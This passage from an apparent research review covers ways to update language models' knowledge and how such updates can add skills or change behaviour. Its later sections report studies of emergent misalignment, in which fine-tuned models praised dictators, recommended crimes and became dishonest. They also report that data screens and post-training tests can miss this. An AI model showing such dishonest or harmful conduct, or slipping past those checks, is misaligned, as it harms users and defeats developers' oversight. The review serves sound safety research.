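Here c(i) is the number of times the current batch reads slot i, B is a set of 1,000 batches of ordinary web text, and b(i) is the number of those batches that read the slot. Search engines use the same score, TF-IDF, to find the words that distinguish one document from others. Suppose a slot gets 1% of the reads in the current batch. If only 9 of the background batches read it, its score is 0.01 × log(1,001/10), or about 0.046. If all 1,000 read it, its score is 0.01 × log(1,001/1,001), which is zero.

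Training then changes only the values of the 500 highest-scoring slots, while the keys, the other slots and the rest of the model stay frozen. Each step therefore updates 0.05% of the 1 million slots. But the selection is repeated at every step, so a thousand steps with no overlap would change half the pool.

In the main test, the model learned 1,000 facts from the quiz collection TriviaQA, one after another, with each batch made up of paraphrases of a single fact. Lin and colleagues then measured the model's score on Natural Questions, a different test of factual knowledge. The score fell by 89% after full training, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory training, which taught the new facts at least as well as the other two methods.

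These are large relative falls from a low starting point. On Natural Questions, the ordinary model probably began with an F1 score of about 0.14. F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. The researchers used the optimizer that worked best for each method: plain gradient descent for the memory slots, and AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, for the other two. They say that sparse training still forgot less when every method used AdamW. The results below come from running the other two methods with plain gradient descent. The first row comes from learning rates so low that the model hardly changed.

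| Method, with plain gradient descent | New facts (F1) | Natural Questions (F1) | Loss on mathematics solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly any change | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| LoRA, run that learned most | 0.58 | 0.09 | 2.2 |
| Full training, run that learned most | 0.65 | 0.01 | 3.5 |
| Sparse memory | above 0.7 | below 0.15 | below 1.5 |

The researchers themselves wrote "below 0.15", which is an odd way to report a score where higher is better and may be a mistake.

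In this experiment, the last column comes closest to measuring a skill. It gives the loss on written solutions to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, although predicting the text of a solution is easier than solving the problem. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 3.5 means that a typical token of a correct solution became about seven times less probable. Memory training avoided that damage.

A single fact usually involves many slots. Lin and colleagues looked for slots that the model read both for a question and for every paraphrase of its answer, and usually found between 100 and 500. For the name of the cat in the British sitcom *Rising Damp* (Vienna), there were 169, and training 25 slots was enough to teach the answer. Longer texts needed more slots. To teach the model 1,824 passages from Wikipedia articles, the researchers trained 10,000 slots per step, or 1% of the pool. The model then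 answered questions about the articles as well as it did after full training or LoRA, and forgot much less.

How well the method protects earlier knowledge depends on the background text. When the researchers used the TriviaQA questions as the background instead of web pages, the model forgot considerably more. By the same logic, with web pages as the background, the method could overwrite a slot that matters for something rare on the web, such as formal proofs.

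### Adding memory layers to existing models

The method would be more useful if it worked on existing models. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced three feed-forward blocks of the post-trained model Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct with new memory layers. This damaged the model, so they first trained the new layers on general conversations to restore it. They then taught it facts from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, while tracking its loss on the mathematics problems in GSM8K. Full training consistently raised this loss, and sparse training raised it far less. The researchers describe the damage from full training as forgetting how to reason, though they too measured loss rather than how many problems the model could solve.

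In a later paper, *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, much the same team (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that replacing the old blocks is a poor idea. They trained the same Qwen model on 60,000 medical exam questions and compared two kinds of memory layer, those that replace the old blocks and those that work beside them. The two memory rows use the team's own slot score, a variant of TF-IDF.

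| Method | Medical exam | TriviaQA | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Memory replacing old blocks | 35.4% | 17.9% | 16.6 |
| Memory beside old blocks | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Full training | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

Placing memory beside the old blocks caused almost no forgetting, but the model learned only about half as much as it did with LoRA. A shorter LoRA run might also have forgotten less, so this result is weaker evidence than the test by Lin and colleagues, in which the memory model learned as much as the others. The update was also less sparse than the 3.125% of slots trained at each step suggests, because different steps could train different slots. Any of the 44 million numbers in the slots' values could change over the whole run.

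Because the exam questions in the test did not appear in training, the slots must have stored something more general than a list of answers. This could be medical facts that come up repeatedly or a better way of handling such questions. Gupta and colleagues did not test code or multi-step reasoning, and they warn that these may degrade differently.

### Lookup tables

A memory layer finds its slots by comparing hidden states, whereas Engram, a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University, uses the wording itself. Engram applies a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any phrase into row numbers in a huge table, to the last two or three tokens (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*). The rows supply a vector, and a gate between 0 and 1 scales it down when it doesn't fit the context.

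The table is meant to reduce the processing a model needs to recognize familiar phrases. In an example the researchers cite, an ordinary model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales" still represents "Wales" as a country in its second layer and doesn't identify Diana until its sixth. A table could supply a representation of the whole phrase in one step.

To test the idea, they trained two mixture-of-experts models, which have many alternative feed-forward blocks and use only a few for each token. Both models had 26.7 billion weights, were trained on the same 262 billion tokens, and used the same amount of computation per token. One model had 5.7 billion of its weights in an Engram table instead of in extra blocks.

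| Test | Without table | With table |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 |

A table for fixed phrases improved reasoning and programming more than it improved factual recall. Cheng and colleagues think the table frees the early layers for other work. In support, they found that the hidden states at layer 5 of the model with the table most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without it.

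The researchers also switched the table off in the finished model, which then kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. They conclude that the table is the main store of facts. That goes a little too far, because a network that has always relied on the table to recognise names would fail factual questions without it, even if the facts were stored elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that a model trained with the table may behave unpredictably without it, and they focus on these two kinds of test because their results are clearest.

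None of this shows that a developer could update only the table. *TF-Engram* (2026) points out that the model learns such a table in training, unlike an outside database. Unrelated phrases can also share a row, so changing the row for one phrase could affect another. The question is already practical because companies have begun to use these tables. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram layers in two of its blocks, and *NGM* (2026) describes a similar lookup in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

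### Databases outside the weights

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, take the facts out of the sum that makes up the ordinary pretraining loss:

L = −Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), over all t not in M

M is the set of tokens that a database supplies. For the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15th, 1769", the model learns during training to request Napoleon's date of birth and to continue the sentence once it has the date, but the loss does not train it to predict the date itself.

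A separate language model marked the facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, producing a database of 54.6 million triplets. A model with 382 million weights and access to this database wrote biographies in which 31.9% of the statements were correct, compared with 14.0% for a model trained on the same text in the usual way. Llama-2-7B, which is about 18 times larger, scored 34.0%. The two small models did about equally well on five tests of language understanding. The researchers could also stop a model from producing a fact by deleting its entry, without further training.

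A GPT-2 model with 355 million weights that retrieved whole Wikipedia articles got 20.1% of its biographical statements right, while a database model of the same size got 23.9%. The retrieval model was better at completing short factual statements, scoring 75.8% to the database model's 58.7%. The comparison is rough because the retrieval model seems to be OpenAI's original GPT-2, which had trained on different text.

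*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stores short passages of free text instead of triplets and uses the model's hidden state as the query. To add a new document, a program marks its facts and runs the model over it once to compute a key for each fact, without changing any weights. On a set of short factual questions, the paper's model with 360 million weights did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and better than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. This test mainly measures the database rather than the model's other abilities. Models this small have hardly any reasoning ability to preserve, so it is still unclear how the approach would affect a large model's skills.

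These designs also need a definition of a fact. Feldman and colleagues defined it as a piece of text that expresses knowledge about the world and fully answers some question. This definition does not clearly exclude a step in a method, which also answers a question. They had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro mark facts in a sample of documents and trained smaller models to mark the rest. On the same Wikipedia text, their scheme produced about 240 million entries, and their version of the triplet scheme produced about 145 million.

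### Whether a separate store keeps skills out

The score used to pick memory slots measures how specific a slot is to the new text, regardless of the kind of text. If the new text were a hundred worked solutions that all used an unfamiliar method, the score would favour the slots most active on that method, and training would change those slots. It is an open question whether the model could then apply the method to new problems, but nothing in the design prevents it.

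Lin and colleagues hope that models will use updates to slots to become better programmers as they gain experience. They describe retrieval as the natural solution today for facts alone, but doubt that it suits reasoning and coding. So their case for writing to slots instead of retrieving documents rests largely on skills, which a knowledge refresh is supposed to leave out.

A model can still gain abilities when the rest of it is frozen. For example, a model that can already program can write new programs once it learns the commands of a new library. How much it gains depends on whether it can reason with the new facts. Edited models mostly could not, and the results of Elhelo and colleagues suggest that a fact learned for one kind of question may not be available for another. Lin and colleagues tested recall with direct questions, so it remains unclear whether models can reason with facts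 stored in memory slots. The trade-off is that a more effective refresh also lets the model do more new things.

Retrieval has the same problem, but it causes no forgetting because it doesn't change the model's weights. However, it requires longer prompts and depends on finding the right document, and Zhao and colleagues saw irrelevant passages distract their small models.

Retrieval and fact databases also have the advantage that people can read them, unlike memory slots and lookup tables. If a rule allowed changes only to a fact store, an inspector could read the new entries and remove any that taught a method. With a memory layer, the inspector could confirm that only certain slots had changed, but would see only numbers in them.

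## How new text also teaches skills

A developer can confine an update to a few memory slots or an outside database and still end up with a more capable model, because of what the new text contains. Some facts explain how to do something. Recent web pages contain worked solutions as well as news, and language models probably wrote a growing share of them. Even plain facts about people and places make some reasoning tasks easier.

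### Facts that are also instructions

Some factual texts also tell the reader how to do something, such as software vulnerability reports, library release notes, laboratory protocols and published proofs. Programming libraries are the best-studied case, because a computer can check whether a program works. The models that Li and colleagues trained only on new pages became slightly better than a retrained model at predicting PyTorch's documentation, but this doesn't show that they could use the documentation to write working code.

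Wang, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *CODESYNC*, tested something close to recitation. They collected real changes to 220 functions and similar components in six Python libraries. Models had to complete a call to the changed function, correct an outdated call, or pick the right call from four options. On the multiple-choice task, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 39% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. The changes go back to January 2023 and DeepSeek-V3's cutoff was July 2024, so its training text probably covered some of them. Having the new pages in the training data was evidently not enough for a model to pick the updated call reliably, at least for the models of that time.

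In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran programs written by models to test whether the models could use library functions added or changed since December 2023. They kept a task for a given model only if the model failed it three times without documentation, which left 1,670 tasks for their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A program passed if it ran and called the function the same way as a reference solution.

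One of them involves DeepChem, a library for chemistry and biology. Its function `get_and_pop_keys` takes named fields out of a record and raises a `KeyError` if one is missing. The task was to take the login fields out of an incoming request and raise a `ValueError` instead if any was missing. Even with the documentation in its prompt, the original model wrote its own loop over the fields and failed because it never called the function. After training on tasks about other functions, the model called `get_and_pop_keys`, caught the `KeyError` and raised the `ValueError`.

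The type of documentation made a large difference to the original model:

| Supplied with the task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8% |
| A description of how the function behaves | 3.2% |
| Its name and parameters | 43.0% |
| Its source code | 50.0% |
| Examples of its use | 67.2% |
| All of these | 71.4% |

Usage examples, the part of the documentation most like worked solutions, helped most. Their advantage was slightly overstated, because Liu, Peng and colleagues had generated the tasks from the same documentation, including the examples. With new examples, the score fell by about 7 points but was still higher than with any other part of the documentation alone. *Learning from Execution* (2026) describes the same difficulty with companies' private libraries. Even with exactly the right documentation, every model solved fewer than 60% of the tasks at the first attempt, and many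 of the failures came from misusing a function or passing results incorrectly from one function to the next.

Liu, Peng and colleagues also put the knowledge into the weights. They trained the model for ten passes on 592 tasks and then tested it, without documentation, on new tasks about the same functions. It solved 97.4% of the tasks it had trained on but only 19.5% of the new ones. Without this training but with the documentation in its prompt, the model solved 65.6%. So the model mostly learned to repeat its training text. But 19.5% is still well above the 1.9% it reached after equally long training on other functions, so the training did slightly improve what it can do.

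The same gap remained with a different way of writing to the weights. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) stored new facts in the rounding error of compressed models, which is the room between the values that a 4-bit weight can take. After an update about a Python library, the models chose the right parameter name at 2.7 to 3.6 times the chance rate. They list as an open question whether this leads to programs that run.

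### How far a dangerous ability depends on knowledge

Researchers who want a model to lack a dangerous ability have tested the link between training text and skills by leaving a subject out of pretraining. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A classifier marked the medical tokens in FineWeb-Edu. One method left those tokens out of the loss, and another also hid them from the model. The largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, then scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores in biology, other sciences and the humanities did not noticeably change.

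Rathi and Radford measure the damage in training computation. When they filtered out single tokens, the model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the model matched an ordinary one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation.

The large difference between those two factors suggests that models learn a good deal from short passages inside unrelated documents. Rathi and Radford give the example of OpenAI's GPT-2, from which researchers could get some basic French even though it trained on English pages that only occasionally quoted a few words of the language. Someone checking a sample of a refresh's documents might see ordinary news and miss passages like these.

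In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing dangerous knowledge, using a public biology test that is harmless in itself but overlaps with what a person would need to know to cause serious harm. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, and for some models they used a list of flagged terms to remove 8% to 9% of the documents. The filtered models did poorly on the test and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted learning the material during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text.

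But the filtered models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt. Their general ability to read and reason was intact, and they lacked only the information, which a search tool could supply. A refresh that included it would add it to the weights, though the models' resistance to further training suggests that this would take a lot of text.

Some developers already depend on such gaps. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. If they later updated the model with newly published genomes without applying the same filter, they would begin to fill the gap.

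These experiments show that a model can lose nearly all its competence in one subject while its general skills stay the same. Such a model lacks knowledge of the subject, which an update that its developer honestly calls factual could provide. The experiments can't show that facts alone can give a model a dangerous ability, because the filters removed explanations and worked cases along with the facts, and multiple-choice exams reward recall.

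### What recent web pages add

Most of the text in an ordinary refresh has nothing to do with hazardous subjects, but it includes many explanations of how to do things. Ruis and colleagues found that models mostly drew on different pretraining documents for each factual question, but tended to draw on the same documents for reasoning questions of the same type. Those shared documents often demonstrated a procedure with formulas or code. New pages that demonstrate procedures should therefore help models solve problems that the pages don't contain. The educational pages that Öncel and colleagues used may have had this effect, since their models' scores rose mainly on ARC-Challenge, a school science test.

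The choice of pages also affects which abilities improve. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a report on its dataset of the same name, found that raising the minimum score for educational value above the usual 3 out of 5 improved results on tests of knowledge and reasoning but significantly lowered them on the common-sense tests HellaSwag and PIQA. A developer who changes the filter between two refreshes would therefore shift the model's skills even if both refreshes covered the same news.

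The FineWeb paper also compares old and new crawls. For each crawl, the researchers trained two 1.8-billion-parameter models on 27 billion tokens each, 192 models in all. Some crawls produced much worse models than others, and the most recent few did well. The researchers checked whether the mix of websites or leaked test questions explained the differences, but found nothing conclusive.

They then considered whether text written by language models had improved the newer crawls. No reliable detector for such text exists, so they counted words and phrases that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". Their frequency stayed flat until a crawl from spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and then rose steeply. They say this is too little evidence to conclude that model-written text improved the newer crawls. They conclude only that it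 did no drastic harm at this scale, and say that larger training runs might turn out differently.

Model-written pages could plausibly teach skills, since a chatbot's posted answer to a mathematics question is a worked solution from a model that may be stronger than the one being trained. Fabre and colleagues got a higher general score from 2024 pages than from 2021 pages, which fits this idea but doesn't test it, because the newer pages differed in many other ways. A proper test would train one model on a crawl that includes model-written pages and another on the same crawl without them, which would first require a way to find those pages.

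New pages can also raise test scores without teaching any skill, if they contain copies of the test questions. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that such leaks have become more common and are a particular risk for models whose developers often refresh the training text. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, found that some quality filters increase the share of leaked test questions, presumably because test questions look like good educational text.

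*Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) gives an example from a test on tax law. Google's Gemini 3 Pro showed signs of having seen about 90% of the test and answered 95% of one type of question correctly. The older GPT-4.1 showed signs of having seen about 30% and answered 86% correctly. Newer models are also better in other respects, so earlier exposure to the test may explain only part of the difference. But when the models translated each case into Prolog, a logic programming language, and a program worked out the answer, scores were only weakly linked to exposure. This suggests that the models had memorised some of the answers they gave correctly without Prolog.

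### How known facts help with reasoning

Facts can improve a model's work even when they describe no procedure. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) measured this in *SYNTHWORLDS* by setting the same tasks in a real world and a renamed one. They took 161,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had a language model turn them into about 6,300 linked pages. In a second copy, they replaced every name and date consistently. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, Toronto became Metrovale, and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. The two worlds have the same structure and nearly the same sentences, but a model's memory of real people and places is useless in the second.

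If P_R is a model's score in the real world and P_S its score in the renamed one, the advantage that known facts give is

KA = P_R − P_S

One task was to answer questions that combine several facts, such as "Who is Ryan Reynolds's birthplace named after?" (George Vancouver). The other was to follow links from a starting page to a target page in at most 30 steps. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Question scores measure overlap with the right answer, and navigation scores are the percentage of target pages reached.

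| Task | Real names | Invented names | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, no documents | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 |
| Questions, one search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 |
| Questions, alternating search and reasoning | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 |
| Questions, all needed documents supplied | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |
| Navigation, only links visible | 50.8 | 19.8 | 31.0 |
| Navigation, page text visible | 52.3 | 30.6 | 21.7 |

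The first row is expected, because models can't recall facts about invented people. The navigation result is more interesting because both worlds contained the links needed to reach the target. Across the six models that Gu and colleagues tested, known facts raised scores by 15 to 31 points when the model saw only links, and by 9 to 22 points when it could also read the pages. The models used what they knew to choose which links to follow. For example, one model looking for the page on the Brussels metropolitan area reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. GPT-5-mini used outside knowledge of this kind in 48% of its steps when it saw only links.

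When the model had all the documents it needed, the advantage of real names disappeared. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two open models from OpenAI all did 2 to 10 points better with the invented names, perhaps because what they remembered no longer interfered with what they were reading. So the models could reason equally well in both worlds, and knowing the facts helped them find the right documents. Some of the advantage in the search rows comes from the search tool, which relies on a language model. In a single search, the tool found 56% of the needed documents in the real world and 45% in the renamed one.

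To a model that has not been refreshed, new people, companies and laws are as unfamiliar as everything in the renamed world. Teaching the model about them could raise its success on tasks that involve them by many points without changing how it reasons. The SynthWorlds figures are best read as an upper limit on this gain, because SynthWorlds renamed everything at once, while most of the world stays the same from one month to the next.

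Edited models could seldom reason with their new facts, but models updated by Liu, Lu and colleagues could combine two facts from separate sentences to answer a question that the training text never answered. They did this about twice as often with the new facts as with facts of the same form from pretraining.

### A line drawn by training method

Next-token training on worked solutions improves what a model can do. A refresh could therefore add skills even under a law that allowed next-token training but forbade reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Such a law seems natural because developers use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning and pretraining to supply knowledge.

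*CodeUpdateArena*, which uses invented changes to Python functions, shows how much the choice of training text matters. Liu, Pandit and colleagues compared two kinds of text for next-token training on three open programming models. One was the official description of a changed function, and the other was a handful of solved problems, two of which used the change. The table shows how often the first program a model wrote worked and used the change.

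| Model | Before | After the description | After solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 4.4% | 4.3% | 22.9% |
| DS-Coder-v1 | 2.9% | 3.1% | 27.7% |
| DS-Coder-v1.5 | 3.2% | 3.6% | 29.4% |

Training on the description achieved almost nothing, even though it stated the fact. Part of the gain from solved problems came from general practice. Training DS-Coder-v1.5 only on problems about *other* changes raised its score on a smaller set of tasks from about 3% to 10%, compared with 35% when problems about the tested changes were included. Both kinds of training also reduced the model's programming skill. Its score on the HumanEval test fell from 67% to 37% after the solved problems and to 56% after the purely factual description.

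Stronger evidence comes from functions that the training never mentioned. Liu, Peng and colleagues set aside 348 of their tasks and trained on about 1,300 that involved other functions. Supervised fine-tuning, which is next-token training on model answers, raised the share of the 348 that the model solved with documentation from 71.3% to 82.8%. RAFT, a variant that mixes retrieved documents into the training, reached 85.3%. Without documentation, neither version solved more than 2.3%. The training therefore taught the model almost nothing about the new functions themselves, but it improved the model's skill at using documentation for them.

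Some of that improvement may come simply from the model choosing to use the new function more often. Before the training, it wrote its own substitute in 6.9% of the tasks, which counts as a failure here even if the program works. Afterwards it did so in 0.3%. That could account for up to 6.6 of the 11.5 points gained by fine-tuning. But the trained model also corrected 16 of the 37 failures that came from errors in the surrounding program, so it had learned more than to use the function the test requires.

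The rule would also exclude some training meant to keep models up to date. *ReCode* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to make models follow notices in their prompts about library changes. The rule would forbid this but allow the fine-tuning in *NovelAPIBench*, which improved much the same skill that *ReCode* aims at. A broader rule that also banned training on preferences would exclude the last stage of Yamamoto and Kawahara's method, which was meant to stop a model from giving outdated answers.

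Researchers disagree about whether training on worked solutions creates a skill or brings out one the model already had. Padmanabhan and colleagues credit post-training with many such skills, but Rathi and Radford write that pretraining supplies the abilities and post-training "simply elicits" them in a usable form. A 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, found that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over abilities it leaves unchanged.

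The filtering experiments suggest that the amount of training needed can help distinguish eliciting an existing ability from teaching something new. O'Brien and colleagues report that when developers try to suppress an ability after pretraining, others can usually restore it within a few hundred steps. When the model never had the knowledge, 10,000 steps did not fully instil it. By that standard, the gain from 1,300 programming tasks was probably mostly elicitation, since the model could already program and solved 71% of the test when given documentation. Knowledge of particular functions was harder to instil, and the model scored 19.5% after ten passes.

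Elicitation is a concern for a ban on added capability because users get a stronger model whether training elicits a skill or teaches a new one, and elicitation takes less text. A thousand worked solutions of 500 tokens each total half a million tokens, less than 0.01% of the 6 billion in the main update by Öncel and colleagues. The solutions would probably have less effect scattered through that much other text than in a separate training run, but none of these studies measured the difference.

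## How factual updates change behaviour

An update can also change a model's dispositions, such as how honest it is and which requests it refuses. Researchers have caused large changes with harmless-looking text, in one experiment by teaching a model a single false fact. There is much less evidence that ordinary recent news has this effect, because most of these experiments used false statements or documents written for the experiment.

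### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful or dishonest behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a post-trained model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in response to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so it depended more on the apparent intent behind the code than on the code itself.

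Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the reported rate of misalignment depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues counted 20% of answers as misaligned on eight selected questions, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. They used a judge model to score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish.

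One explanation is that bad training data pushes a model towards imitating the kind of author who would write it, and such an author would give bad answers on other subjects too. Nadaf tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model read the same answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as cautious, and Nadaf recorded how its hidden states differed. During a harmful fine-tuning run, blocking the directions in which they differed cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. But the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. In Nadaf's runs, insecure code also caused no more misalignment than the security-course version, so Betley and colleagues' contrast does not show up in every model.

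*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) adds that some of the effect may be hard to separate from catastrophic forgetting. A model that loses part of its post-training will behave worse even if the new data taught it nothing bad. Any experiment on factual updates therefore needs a comparison model trained the same way on harmless data.

### Training on wrong answers

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) asked whether false but otherwise harmless answers can cause emergent misalignment. They had a model write wrong answers about school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, then rewrite them three times, making them more wrong each time. Another model graded the answers, and the researchers sorted them into five sets of increasing wrongness, with a set of correct answers as a control.

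Samples from a small Qwen model show how widely the wrong answers vary in severity. For a mathematics problem whose correct answer is 108, one answer from the mildest set is 110, while one from the worst set is 240, based on a misreading of most of the problem. The Eiffel Tower is in Madrid in the mildest set and floating in the Gulf of Mexico in the worst.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each set and asked it unrelated questions. Misaligned answers rose from 4% after the mildest mathematics set to over 60% after the worst, and the other three subjects showed the same pattern. Within each subject, the less the original model believed the training answers, the more misaligned it became, with correlations above 0.8 on Betley and colleagues' questions and above 0.7 on a second set from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). General ability changed little, apart from small losses in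 knowledge (measured by MMLU) after some trivia sets and in instruction following after some cooking sets.

"Belief" here is measured by the probability the model gives each option in a multiple-choice question, and by a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the hidden states whether a statement is true. After training, the model gave wrong answers when it wrote freely but still gave true answers higher probability in multiple-choice questions, while the probe became less accurate at distinguishing true statements from false ones. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this disagreement internal inconsistency and think it causes the misalignment.

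These sets can't settle that, because the wronger answers were also more absurd, and those graded most wrong were nonsensical or contradicted basic knowledge. Somebody who writes that the Eiffel Tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico is joking or lying, and the model may have learned to imitate such a person. The pattern also differed between behaviours in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, where misalignment rose with wrongness but refusals had already disappeared after training on the mildest set.

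### Changing a single fact

The second experiment comes closer to a knowledge refresh. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues collected 20 candidate facts from Wikipedia's current events page and kept the 12 that were already firmly established in the model. Despite the source, some of these are textbook facts, such as which ocean is the largest.

For each fact they prepared 120 questions that did not assume either answer. Some of the questions on Brexit ask about the 2016 referendum directly, while others only depend on it, such as a request to plan a weekend in Paris for someone who lives in London. The model wrote answers under three different instructions:

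| Version | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|
| True | A description of the real events, which the model is to treat as certain |
| Instructed | An order to answer questions on this subject incorrectly, using one false claim, and never to admit that the claim is false |
| Immersive | A description of a world where the false claim is true, with its consequences, which the model is to treat as known fact |

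The researchers then removed the instructions and trained the model on the questions and answers alone. In the Brexit example, the false claim was that Remain had won by 52% to 48% and Britain had stayed in the European Union. After training on the instructed version, every model gave the false answer to new questions, so the models differed only in how much of the old belief survived. The researchers measured that with the probe:

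surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts. A value well above zero means that the true fact still outranks the false one inside the model. At zero or below, the false fact has taken its place.

Misalignment rose with surviving belief, with a correlation across the facts of 0.96 on Betley and colleagues' questions and 0.77 on AISI's. The 0.96 figure apparently leaves out Pluto, which caused more misalignment than its surviving belief would predict. Models trained on the true version stayed at the base rate. They had the same kind of training on the same questions, so this is evidence against forgetting as the main cause.

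The immersive version caused less misalignment than the instructed version for all 12 facts when measured with Betley and colleagues' questions, and for 11 of the 12 when measured with AISI's. In most cases it also replaced the old belief. The difference between the versions was largest for Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, and was almost zero for three political and cultural news items, including the writer Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize.

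The appendix also reports other test results for Brexit and Germany's 2024 cannabis law. MMLU scores stayed within about one point of the original model's. On a test of following precise instructions, the misaligned models scored five to eight points below the models trained on the true version. Willingness to help with harmful requests followed no pattern. On a standard harm score, where higher is worse, the instructed Brexit model got 0.042 and the model trained on the true version got 0.020. For the cannabis law, the instructed model got 0.018 and the model trained on the true version got 0.038. All four scores are very low, so a developer who tested only refusals and knowledge would probably have missed the change.

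Surviving belief can't be the whole cause, because the immersive models were less misaligned than the instructed ones at the same level of surviving belief. The instructions may explain part of this difference. The model had been told to be wrong and to hide it when it wrote the instructed answers, and their wording may carry traces of that role even with the instructions removed. Training on those answers could then teach the role along with the fact, much as training on insecure code seems to teach the character of its author.

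### What a screen of the training text can miss

If harmless-looking text can misalign a model, a developer would want to detect it before training. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tried several screens on the data for seven of the facts. Two screens, Llama Guard (a safety classifier from Meta) and GPT-4o (prompted to score each answer for harm), used only the text. The table shows the share of answers each one flagged.

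| Training text | Llama Guard | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| False facts (the most-flagged set) | 2.25% | 1.25% |
| Bad medical advice | 75.8% | 95.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| Good medical advice | 18.3% | 0% |
| Prudent financial advice | 48.8% | 0% |

Most of the false-fact sets got no flags. Llama Guard's results for good advice suggest that its flags depend partly on the topic. Neither screen could distinguish the instructed version from the immersive one.

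A much simpler classifier that only counts words distinguished the two versions 89% of the time. When the researchers trained it on six facts and tested it on the seventh, its accuracy was only 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two versions differ in wording, but the word counts gave no general sign of which would do more damage.

They also used persona vectors, which are directions in a model's hidden states that correspond to traits such as dishonesty or sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree). This method runs the training text through the original model and measures how strongly each trait shows up. Both false versions scored higher than the true one on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, so the vectors detected the falsehood. The researchers conclude in the main text that the vectors don't distinguish the two false versions, but in the appendix the instructed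 version scored higher on sycophancy for all seven facts, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. They suspect that this reflects the instruction to assert a claim without qualification rather than the coming misalignment. A developer would also have had to know in advance to look at sycophancy.

Similarly, *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found in three small models that fine-tuning on data with harmless content can still weaken refusals.

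Tests run after training can also miss misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes misaligned models that were trained further on helpful and harmless conversations. The more of this training they had, the better they did on standard questions. But even after the longest training, they still gave misaligned answers when given a coding prompt that resembled the data that had misaligned them. A developer who repeats post-training after a refresh might therefore hide a problem from the usual tests without removing it. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, however, think standard tests would catch the misalignment they found, because it was broad.

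### From false facts to real updates

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues argue that a model treats any update that contradicts its earlier knowledge as a falsehood, even if the update is true. If so, a refresh could cause misalignment just by correcting outdated facts. The argument deserves attention, but their experiment differs from a real refresh, mostly in ways that make the danger look larger.

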